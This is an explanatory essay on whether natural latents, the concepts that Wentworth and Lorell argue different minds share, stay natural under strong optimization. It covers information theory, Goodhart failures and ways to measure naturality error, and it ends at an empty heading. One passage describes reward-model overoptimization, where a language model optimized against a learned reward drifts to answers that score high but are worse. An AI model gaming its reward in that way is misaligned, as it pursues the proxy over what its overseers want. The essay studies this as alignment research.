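# Whether natural latents stay natural under strong optimization

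## Latent variables, mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent for short, is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly and that summarizes or explains what people do observe. Examples are the temperature of a gas and the bias of a loaded die. A natural latent is a latent that meets two statistical conditions. The first, mediation, is that once one knows the latent's value, the separate pieces of the world it summarizes, called its observables, give no further information about each other. The second, redundancy, is that one can work out the latent's value from any single observable. The idea comes from the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they prove that, under certain assumptions, natural latents are exactly the concepts that one mind can be sure will translate into the concepts of another.

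The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth discusses in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), is the claim that many minds, human or artificial, will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. If this is right, people could locate one of these concepts inside an AI and give it to the system as a goal, with some assurance that the system and its designers mean the same thing by it.

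However, both conditions are averages over a probability distribution, usually that of ordinary data, and a system that strongly optimizes for a goal may bring about states that almost never occur in such data. Whether a natural latent remains one in those states is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some information theory.

### Entropy, mutual information, KL divergence and selection

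The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average of log2(1/P(x)) over the values of X. It measures uncertainty in bits, and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to predict. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty left in Y after learning X. For example, a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits of entropy, and 2 bits remain after learning whether the roll was odd or even.

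Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose two fair coins land the same way up nine times in ten. The first coin has 1 bit of entropy, which falls to 0.47 bits once the second is known, so the coins share 0.53 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same quantity when Z is already known.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q), measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is the average of log2(P(x)/Q(x)) over states x drawn from P. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, treating it as fair gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per flip. This equals the mutual information of the linked coins because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, from the true joint distribution to one in which the two variables keep their own frequencies but are independent.

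All these averages weight each state by its probability, so they depend on which distribution is used. The reference distribution P is the one over which the conditions were checked, usually the distribution of the training data. An optimizer shifts probability towards the states it prefers, and "k bits of selection" measures how far. A new distribution Q is within k bits of selection of P if Q(x) ≤ 2^k · P(x) for every state x. Discarding all but the best eighth of a set of samples is 3 bits of selection. Drawing 1,024 samples and keeping the one with the highest score is at most 10 bits, because no state can be more than 1,024 times as likely to win as to appear in a single draw. Under 10 bits of selection, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about one in a thousand, and under 20 bits the event can become certain. If P gives a state zero probability, so does Q for any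 finite k, so the measure does not cover an optimizer that builds something P rules out.

### The two conditions

Let X1, …, Xn be the observables and Λ a latent. Mediation holds exactly if, for every value of Λ, the observables are independent:

P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ) · … · P(Xn | Λ)

Real cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure the failure as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that factorizes in this way, and mediation holds to within ε if

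D( P(Λ, X) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X1 | Λ) · … · P(Xn | Λ) ) ≤ ε

With two observables, the left-hand side is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still share once the latent is known.

Redundancy holds exactly, with no error, when the latent can be computed from each observable alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) and so on. It holds to within ε if H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i, meaning that on average at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after seeing any one observable. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this condition with a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, any one of which is enough to tell the bicycle's colour. The naturality error of a latent is the number of bits by which mediation or redundancy fails.

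Either condition is trivial to satisfy without the other. A constant latent is perfectly redundant because its value is known without observing any variable, and a latent that copies X1 is a perfect mediator. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen use these two latents in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* to show that every distribution has an approximate natural latent if one tolerates enough error. For the pair of linked coins, the constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits and the copy has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. A claim that some concept is an approximate natural latent is therefore uninformative unless it includes the size of the error.

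*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the standard example of a biased die, rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches of rolls are the observables. Mediation holds because, given the die's bias (the probabilities of its six faces), the first batch doesn't help predict the second. Redundancy holds because either batch alone gives a good estimate of the bias, but only "to reasonable precision". For a face that comes up about one time in six, 1,000 rolls fix the probability to within a percentage point or two. A batch of that size can't determine the fourth decimal place, so the latent has to be a rounded bias.

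If the latent is rounded so coarsely that it records only whether the die favours the six, the first batch still carries plenty of information about the second, which increases the mediation error. Recording too many digits increases the redundancy error. Even the best compromise leaves some error, which does not disappear with longer batches because they sharpen the estimates but mediation then requires proportionally finer rounding. Longer batches do increase the total information that the two batches share, so the remaining error becomes small by comparison.

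Whether redundancy holds also depends on how one divides the world into observables. A single roll gives almost no information about the bias, so redundancy in the form above fails when each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, although any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, partly because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

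Their other main example is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a fixed container, where the observables are the molecular states of separate chunks, each small but containing very many molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all chunks give the same one. Because the molecules move chaotically, two chunks that are not too close together have nearly independent states given the temperature. The example requires equilibrium because, while a flame heats one end of the container, chunks at the two ends give different readings, so there is no single temperature that can be estimated from every chunk.

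### When an exact natural latent exists

Some distributions have no natural latent except at a large error. In the exact case with two observables, redundancy means that they satisfy a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, so some feature of X1 always equals some feature of X2. Mediation then requires that X1 and X2 be independent given the value of that feature. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint.

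If two strings of twenty random bits always agree on their first ten bits and are independent on their last ten, the shared ten bits are an exact natural latent. The linked coins have no exact natural latent. They usually agree, but all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so the only feature that always matches is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the coins dependent. The same argument applies to any pair of observables for which every combination of values is possible, so such a pair is either independent or has no exact natural latent. For dependent observables, an exact natural latent therefore depends on some combinations being impossible, and a good approximate one depends on their being very rare.

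Information theorists already knew redundancy by itself as a "common part." *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) defines a common part of several variables as a variable that is almost surely a function of each of them. Every distribution has a maximal common part, unique up to relabeling, though it may be only a constant. An exact natural latent is a maximal common part that also mediates, and in most distributions the maximal common part does not.

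### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem of the 2025 paper connects two latents that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell explain the two-observable case by treating Λ as the only channel between X1 and X2, so anything the two have in common must have passed through it. Λ′ can be computed in full from either X1 or X2, so it passed through the channel, and someone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. The proof is short. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent once Λ is fixed, and so are any quantities computed from them separately. The value of Λ′ computed from X1 is therefore independent of the value computed from X2. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ cannot vary while Λ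 is fixed.

The theorem tolerates error. If mediation holds to within ε_med and redundancy to within ε_red, then for two observables

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

The three terms together limit how uncertain someone who knows Λ can be about Λ′. Looking at X1 would remove all but ε_red bits of that uncertainty. The part X1 removes is the information it shares with Λ′ beyond what passes through Λ. Since X2 almost determines Λ′, this part can exceed the information that X1 shares with X2 beyond Λ, which is ε_med, by at most another ε_red. In an example with two batches of coin flips, Wentworth and Lorell put the whole bound at about 0.12 bits.

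A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. For example, if temperature is natural over two chunks of gas, and a complete record of the molecules between them makes the chunks independent, then that record must also determine the temperature. A natural latent also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. In the gas example, any other fact that can be read off each chunk, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C, is a function of the temperature. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels, or nearly the same in the approximate case.

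### Translation between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell present the theorem as an answer to an old problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions but have quite different internal structures. In their setting, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same environment using their own latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that hers could in principle be computed from his.

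Naturality of Alice's latent is sufficient for guaranteed translation, because Bob's latent mediates and hers is redundant, so the theorem applies directly. More surprisingly, naturality is also necessary. Bob can choose any mediator, and X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, because once he knows X1, learning X2 tells him nothing more about it. He could therefore use either X1 or X2 as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it redundant. Both sufficiency and necessity survive small errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions.

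The result rests on these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob predict the observables identically. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
- They divide that part of the world into the same observables.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the observables under that agent's own model. (For the necessity half, Alice's latent has to be a mediator from the start. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of everything and conveys nothing.)

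The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. They have to agree only about the observables in question and may disagree about everything else. The theorems still hold with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but generally not with small errors in this agreement. A human and an AI that is much better at prediction would not meet the condition. The assumption is more plausible for parts of the world that the AI predicts no better than people do.

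The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it gives no method for finding this translation, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't show that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell support that claim with an intuition that a system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow internal channel has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and that a system that must not depend on any single input has reason to track what is redundant. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they cite babies learning new words from a handful of examples, human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and engineers successfully merging separately trained networks. The evidence from networks is weaker, because today's networks learn from much the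 same human text and images, and this overlap in data could explain much of the overlap in concepts.

### Deterministic and stochastic natural latents

The definition of redundancy above, with H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε, belongs to what Wentworth and Lorell call deterministic natural latents. Their earlier, stochastic definition keeps mediation but loosens redundancy, requiring only that I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε, so that each observable adds almost nothing about the latent once the other is known. For example, if the result of an unrelated coin flip is attached to an exact natural latent, someone who has seen X1 still learns nothing more about the enlarged latent from X2. The stochastic conditions therefore hold, but the deterministic ones fail because no observable reveals the coin. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, since it is enough to find three variables each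 of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one with an error not much larger. In the exact case, this is easy to show by discarding extra randomness such as the coin.

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof for the approximate case, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step and produced counterexamples to that step with unbounded error. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it and withdrew the claim. The theorems of the September 2025 paper do not depend on the claim, because they use the deterministic definition throughout, but it is now unproven that this definition loses no generality. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In their numerical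 searches over small distributions, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (11 August 2026) gives a new proof that, for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1,771 times the summed errors of any stochastic one. Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. A reader who had formalized the conjecture independently, without AI, confirmed that the proof also covers that version, which is evidence that the machine-checked statement is the intended one. By late August, commenters on the post had reported lowering the constant to 698 and then to 96. They also reported that it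 cannot be lower than about 1.95, and that a similar bound, which depends on the number of observables, holds for more than two.

The claim fails in a neater form, which would guarantee a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only modestly more redundancy error. A commenter obtained a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5, a latent that copies X1 with some small probability and is otherwise blank. It has slightly less mediation error than an always-blank latent and slightly more redundancy error, and no deterministic latent can achieve that reduction with so small an increase in redundancy error.

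The conjecture is thus settled for the sum of the errors, though the constant, 96, is still too large to be of much practical use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees that a deterministic latent exists with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, but for two binary observables a constant latent already does about as well.

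## The argument that optimization leaves the region where the conditions hold

The worry about natural latents under optimization is a special case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. A more popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In both versions, someone optimizes a proxy for their goal because the two have been correlated in the past. A natural latent that designers give an AI as its target is such a proxy, because they choose it for how well it matches their own concept over ordinary data.

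### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal, and illustrates them with height and basketball. Regressional failure happens because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well. In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the choice of proxy, as when a hopeful player lies about his height.

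The remaining mechanism, extremal failure, matters most for natural latents. States in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary states in which people observed its relation to the goal. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

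*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, suggests that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a proxy's good record under weak optimization is poor evidence of how it will do under strong optimization.

### Extremal failure in detail

In Garrabrant's mathematical example, selecting for a proxy raises the goal for a long time and then lowers it. The proxy U and the goal V are correlated and normally distributed, except that all points outside a large circle centred on the average are removed. The circle represents a limit on what is possible and is unrelated to the correlation. If we draw a number of points and keep the one with the highest U, increasing the number of draws at first tends to raise both U and V. Eventually, the selected point lies close to where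 U is greatest on the circle, and V there is only average.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5 standard deviations. The circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so a modest sample would look normally distributed. The winner's average V peaks at about 2.6 standard deviations after several thousand draws, or 12 to 13 bits of selection. After about 40 trillion draws, or 45 bits, the winner typically has a U above 4.9 and therefore a V below 1. The correlation across the whole population is still about 0.8, because such points are too rare to affect it.

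Without the circle, the winner's V would keep rising by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation that U gained. V's smaller gain is regressional failure, which is present whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. It makes the proxy an overestimate, but the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice, and Garrabrant calls this failure by far the most benign of the four. A reply to him, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that it isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because the proxy measures the goal no worse at the top of the range than in the middle.

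Regressional failure can be more or less harmful depending on the size of the rare errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring states falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" only for cases where the goal's expected value falls as selection on the proxy increases. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarizes both results, optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier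 tail and gets worse as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier. A proxy can therefore become harmful without any boundary like Garrabrant's circle. This matters for natural latents because a naturality error is an average, which doesn't show how heavy the tail is.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal failure into two variants. The first is model insufficiency, where a learned relationship is approximately right in the observed region, but selection moves to a region where the approximation is bad. For example, an analyst might fit a simple curve because the higher-order terms are too small to notice in the data, then select for values at which those terms dominate. The second is a change in regime, where the learned relationship is correct in the observed region, but a different one holds past some boundary. For example, wind speed varies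 with height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it, so a better model of the lower layer would not help someone selecting for great heights.

A latent could fail because a network learned a summary that is slightly wrong on its training data and badly wrong elsewhere. It could also fail if the network learned exactly the right summary, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, but that summary is then applied to a gas that is not at equilibrium.

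Both variants require only selection, which means choosing among states that would have arisen anyway. Causal failure requires intervention, and Garrabrant points out that it disappears if one only samples states with a high proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. They classify interventions by whether they act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link in the causal chain between them, or directly on the proxy, as when a teacher changes the recorded grades. An AI that acts in the world will do more than select, so evidence from selection alone may not apply to it.

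*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes what looks like extremal failure in a machine learning system. Developers optimize a language model's answers against a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. As optimization continues, the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. The paper compares the reward model's scores with those of a "gold" model, which stands in for true quality, and finds that the gold score can rise and then fall. In its hypothetical example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even after added length stops improving them. The paper suggests that extremal failure is probably the main reason for the fall, but this is an interpretation of the curves and was not measured separately.

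### The argument in premises

Applied to natural latents, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Naturality error is an average over the reference distribution.
2. States that are rare under the reference distribution barely affect that average.
3. A strong optimizer selects states that are rare under the reference distribution.
4. Therefore a low naturality error is little evidence that mediation and redundancy hold in the states the optimizer selects.

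The first premise follows from the definitions, though exact natural latents might seem to be an exception. Exact redundancy holds with probability 1, so selecting among the states that the reference distribution allows cannot violate it.

Even an exact natural latent is natural only relative to a distribution, because selection can break exact mediation while redundancy still holds. In the earlier example, two twenty-bit strings share their first ten bits and nothing else. Suppose we keep only the samples in which the last ten bits of the two strings together contain an even number of ones. This is one bit of selection, and it leaves redundancy intact. But the end of one string now reveals whether the end of the other has an odd or even number of ones, so the mediation error of the shared ten bits rises from zero to one bit.

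The second premise requires a limit on how badly the conditions fail in the rare states. If redundancy fails by 10 bits in a one-in-a-million state, that adds 0.00001 bits to the average, but a failure of a million bits in the same state adds 1 bit. Failures that large require latents that carry a lot of information, like the two in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that differ by about a million bits. A rounded temperature with a thousand possible values cannot leave an observer with more than 10 bits of uncertainty, so the premise holds for the redundancy of simple latents.

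The troublesome states also don't have to be very rare. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually gives the same answer, and the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. Most of this error comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the two batches often disagree. About 6% of coins are this close to fair, so an optimizer that preferred them would need only about four bits of selection to get one. Among those coins the error is most of a bit, for a latent with only one bit of entropy.

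Selection of k bits can multiply the redundancy error by as much as 2^k, but whether it raises the error depends on which states the optimizer selects. For example, an optimizer that selected heavily biased coins would reduce the error almost to zero.

That is one reason the third premise is the weakest. It is false of a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C, because the states the thermostat brings about are ordinary. The usual support for the premise is a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which the philosopher Sven Neth re-examines in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each of which has a lower bound and takes resources to raise. The proxy depends on only some of these features. Neth explains that fully maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lower bound. If one of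 them were any higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes.

If ordinary data rarely contain states with features at their lower bounds, the theorem supports the third premise. But it describes the limit of complete maximization and gives no rate, so it doesn't show that a system that stops earlier will reach unusual states. The extremes are also not always worse than the starting point. Neth considers a case in which the true value of a state is happiness x plus beauty y, resources limit the two to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of about 4.25. That is less than the 6 from starting with 3 of each, but slightly more than the 4 from starting with 2 of each.

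Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the concept is not guaranteed to stay natural under strong optimization, not that it fails. Suppose an AI heats a gas in a sealed container as much as it can and then lets it settle. A gas at 1,000 K may be extremely rare in ordinary data, but at equilibrium its temperature is still a natural latent. The reason to expect this is that the physics of equilibrium applies at 1,000 K as well as at 300 K. A low naturality error over ordinary gases would not be enough to establish it.

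In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth writes that optimization by default pushes things into new regimes, but he does not accept that every proxy must eventually break. He looks for "True Names", mathematical formulations of concepts that continue to work in those regimes. His example is a secure device that leaks radio signals. If its designers ensure only that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret one, a clever adversary may still recover information by using more complicated statistics. If they ensure that the two signals have zero mutual information, the adversary cannot learn anything about the secret signal from the leaked one, whatever statistics they use.

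The example supports his claim, but only because the mutual information is exactly zero. A mutual information of 0.001 bits could come from a device that broadcasts a secret bit in full one time in a thousand. An adversary who can create the conditions that trigger the broadcast will get the bit every time. Natural latents in practice are nearly always approximate, so they resemble this device.

### A gas at two temperatures

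A gas can also leave the region where temperature is natural. Suppose a fixed wall divides a sealed container of helium into two equal halves, with the same number of atoms on each side. The wall lets heat through slowly, and both halves have settled at 300 K. Someone then heats one half to 400 K and cools the other to 200 K. The energy of such a gas is proportional to its temperature, so the total energy is unchanged.

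Chunks in one half now indicate 400 K and chunks in the other indicate 200 K, so redundancy fails for the container as a whole. Within each half, the chunks still indicate the same temperature and are still nearly independent given it. Each half therefore still has a local temperature, at least until enough heat leaks through the wall to equalize the two.

Mediation and redundancy apply to a distribution of states, not to a single state, so the example needs many runs in which both the starting temperature and the amount of heat moved vary. A chunk from one half then reveals the temperature of that half but not of the other. If the total energy were known and the same in every run, the two temperatures would always average 300 K, and a reading of 400 K on one side would imply 200 K on the other. Redundancy would hold again, but for a different latent, the division of energy between the halves.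 A high reading would imply opposite things about that division depending on which side it came from.

The result also depends on the choice of observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe average energy as a natural latent between the states of a gas at different times, because chaos quickly erases all other information about the earlier state. In the divided container, the full state of the gas at either time still determines its average energy, so redundancy holds. But mediation fails if which side is hot varies from run to run and the wall has kept the halves apart, because one can then predict which half will be hot later from the earlier state but not from the average energy.

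How unusual is this state for a gas at equilibrium? Thermodynamic entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microscopic states, and it is greatest at equilibrium, as *Entropy and Temperature* explains. For N atoms in two equal halves of fixed volume, the change in entropy is

ΔS = ¾ N k [ln(400/300) + ln(200/300)] = ¾ N k ln(8/9) ≈ −0.088 N k

where k is Boltzmann's constant, the conversion factor between temperature and energy, and not a number of bits. Dividing by k ln 2 gives a cost of about 0.13 bits per atom. The probability of finding the gas in such a state by chance is therefore roughly 2^(−0.13N). That is about one in 7,000 for 100 atoms and one in 10^38 for 1,000. A litre of helium at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.4 × 10^22 atoms, so the fluctuation would take about 3 × 10^21 bits of selection.

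Waiting for this state to arise on its own is hopeless. *VI.Palermo Colloquium Entropy*, a set of lecture slides by the physicist Peter Hänggi, gives the two relevant laws: an isolated gas in a fixed volume settles into a unique equilibrium, and heat does not flow from a colder body to a hotter one by itself. A heat pump, the mechanism in a refrigerator, can produce the state easily because it uses outside work and increases entropy elsewhere. For a litre of gas in surroundings at 300 K, the theoretical minimum work is about 9 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 90 centimetres. The pump must pass the same amount of energy to the surroundings as heat to keep the total energy of the gas fixed. A real pump would need more work, but still very little.

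Rarity under the reference distribution therefore does not measure how hard a state is to bring about. The figure of 3 × 10^21 bits applies to someone who can only examine samples of equilibrium gas and keep the most lopsided one, not to a system that can switch on a pump. Conversely, rain tomorrow may have a probability of one half, and so require only one bit of selection, even if nobody can make it rain.

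The figure also depends on using equilibrium gas as the reference. Ordinary data include kitchens and refrigerators, and if one container in a million has halves at such different temperatures, the state is only 20 bits away. A system trained on such data would have seen examples of gases with no single temperature, and might have learned the local concept from the start. It would have had no such examples to learn from if nothing in its data had produced the state, even if one of its own actions could easily do so.

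## Measuring the conditions and how much selection they survive

How much selection a latent can survive depends on the size of its naturality error over the reference distribution and on where in the distribution that error lies. If the error is spread evenly over all states, ten bits of selection may not change it at all, but if it all comes from one state in a thousand, the same selection can multiply it by a thousand.

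### Choosing the observables and the latent

Each observable should be a chunk of the world large enough to identify the latent by itself. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two single flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no good natural latent, because they are too little data to identify the bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, two flips share only 0.08 bits of information, while two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits.

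The chunks should also be far enough apart, in space or in time, to be independent once the latent is known.

The latent's definition must specify its precision, which is easy to get wrong. The bias of a die is approximately natural over many rolls, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the exact frequencies of the six faces in those rolls satisfy neither condition. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and every roll except one can work out the missing roll by counting. Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this kind of excess precision.

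The damage can be large. Suppose the latent for the two batches of coin flips is the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips. Someone who knows this total can subtract the heads in the first batch to get the number in the second, so the two batches are strongly dependent given the latent. The mediation error is about 5.1 bits, which is worse than the 3.9 bits for a constant latent, which carries no information.

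Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by drawing a bias at random from those that are plausible given the flips, which destroys the information in the last digits. Rounding the estimated bias also destroys this information and keeps the latent deterministic, but someone has to choose how coarsely to round.

### Estimating the two errors

Redundancy is the easier condition to estimate. Researchers can train a model to predict the latent from a single observable and measure its average log loss on fresh data. This loss is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct value. Any predictor's expected log loss is at least H(Λ | Xi), the redundancy error, so the measured loss is an upper estimate of that error, and a better predictor brings it closer to the true value. This has to be done for every observable, because the definition requires each one to determine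 the latent.

Mediation is harder to test because the available evidence can refute it but not confirm it. One can train one model to predict X2 from the latent and another to predict it from the latent and X1, then compare their losses. If X1 clearly helps, mediation fails. If it doesn't, the observables may be independent given the latent, or the model may have been too weak to find the connection. For example, most simple predictors would fail to detect the dependence between two long bit strings whose combined parity is always even.

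A measured error also needs a baseline. For mediation, this is the error of a constant latent, which equals all the information the observables share. A latent with a mediation error of 0.08 bits therefore accounts for none of that information if the observables are two single coin flips, but almost all of it if they are batches of 1,000 flips.

An identity in *approximate natural latents have exact prices* provides both a check on the estimates and a limit on how small they can be. It uses the looser, stochastic form of redundancy, in which the error is what one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. For any latent over any two observables,

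I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = [I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2)] + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The bracket is the information the latent carries about the observables minus the information the observables share with each other, and the last term is the mediation error. If separate estimates of these quantities do not satisfy the equation, at least one estimate is wrong.

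The post then works out the smallest possible errors for two jointly normal observables. If the latent must mediate exactly, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits, where ρ is the correlation between the observables. This floor approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero if the observables are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers the floor, but at correlations close to 1 no latent can bring all three errors below about 0.2 bits. The floors also apply to the stricter definition of redundancy, because I(Λ; X2 | X1) cannot exceed H(Λ | X1).

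The half-bit also appears when one estimates the bias of a die from two long runs of rolls. The bias mediates exactly between the runs, but adding the second run doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. An error of a few tenths of a bit therefore doesn't always mean the latent was badly chosen. Two normal observables with a correlation of 0.99 share 2.8 bits, so a latent with errors of 0.2 bits still captures most of that shared information.

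### Where the error lies in the coin example

Wentworth and Lorell's example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips is simple enough to work through in full. The latent is the median of the first batch, which records whether at least 500 of its flips came up heads.

The first batch determines this latent exactly, so the redundancy error comes entirely from having to guess it from the second batch. Let a be the number of heads in the first batch and b the number in the second. Since every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, so are all 1,001 values of b, and once b is known, the probability of a is

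P(a | b) = [1000! / (a! (1000 − a)!)] · [1001! / (b! (1000 − b)!)] · [(a + b)! (2000 − a − b)! / 2001!]

Adding this up over all a from 500 to 1,000 gives the probability that the first batch has a median of heads. The uncertainty about the latent is then the entropy of a coin flip with that probability. Averaging this entropy over all values of b gives the 0.058 bits that Wentworth and Lorell report.

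Very few values of b contribute to the average. If the second batch has 500 heads, the first batch is almost equally likely to fall on either side, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. At 530 heads, the uncertainty is about 0.42 bits, and at 600 heads it is less than 0.0001 bits.

Suppose an optimizer keeps only the runs in which the second batch has between 470 and 530 heads. This keeps 61 of the 1,001 equally likely values, which takes log2(1001/61) ≈ 4.04 bits of selection. The selection changes how often each b occurs but not P(a | b), so the new error is the plain average of the uncertainty over those 61 values. For these values, the formula is very close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 22 heads. A normal distribution with the formula's exact mean and variance gives an error of 0.775 bits. The same approximation over all 1,001 values gives 0.058 bits, which matches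 the published figure.

| Second batches kept | Bits of selection | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.058 |
| 470 to 530 heads | 4.04 | 0.775 |
| 490 to 510 heads | 5.58 | 0.97 |
| Exactly 500 heads | 9.97 | 1.00 |
| All except 470 to 530 heads | 0.09 | 0.012 |

About 81% of the original error comes from the 6% of batches with 470 to 530 heads. Removing those batches takes less than a tenth of a bit of selection and reduces the error to about a fifth of its original size.

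The same calculation gives a general way to find the worst case. For each state in a sample, we measure how badly a single observable predicts the latent, then sort the states by that loss. An optimizer with k bits of selection can at most concentrate on the worst 2^−k of the distribution, so the average loss over that fraction is the highest average loss it can cause. In the coin example, the worst 61 values of b are the batches with 470 to 530 heads, so no other rule that selects on the second batch alone can produce an error above 0.775 bits with the same amount of selection.

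A selection rule that uses both batches can do more damage. The two medians differ in about 1.8% of runs, so an optimizer can make them differ every time with about 5.8 bits of selection. The redundancy error is then zero, because anyone who knows about the selection can read the second batch and infer the opposite. But a predictor trained on the reference distribution would nearly always favour the wrong answer. Measuring the original predictor's loss is therefore safer than retraining one on the selected states.

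The coin example also shows why one has to measure both conditions. The median has a low redundancy error but is a poor mediator. It indicates which side of one half the bias is probably on but almost nothing about how far away, so it leaves about 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained. In this example, the bias itself is the mediating latent.

### Selecting on the latent or on a readout

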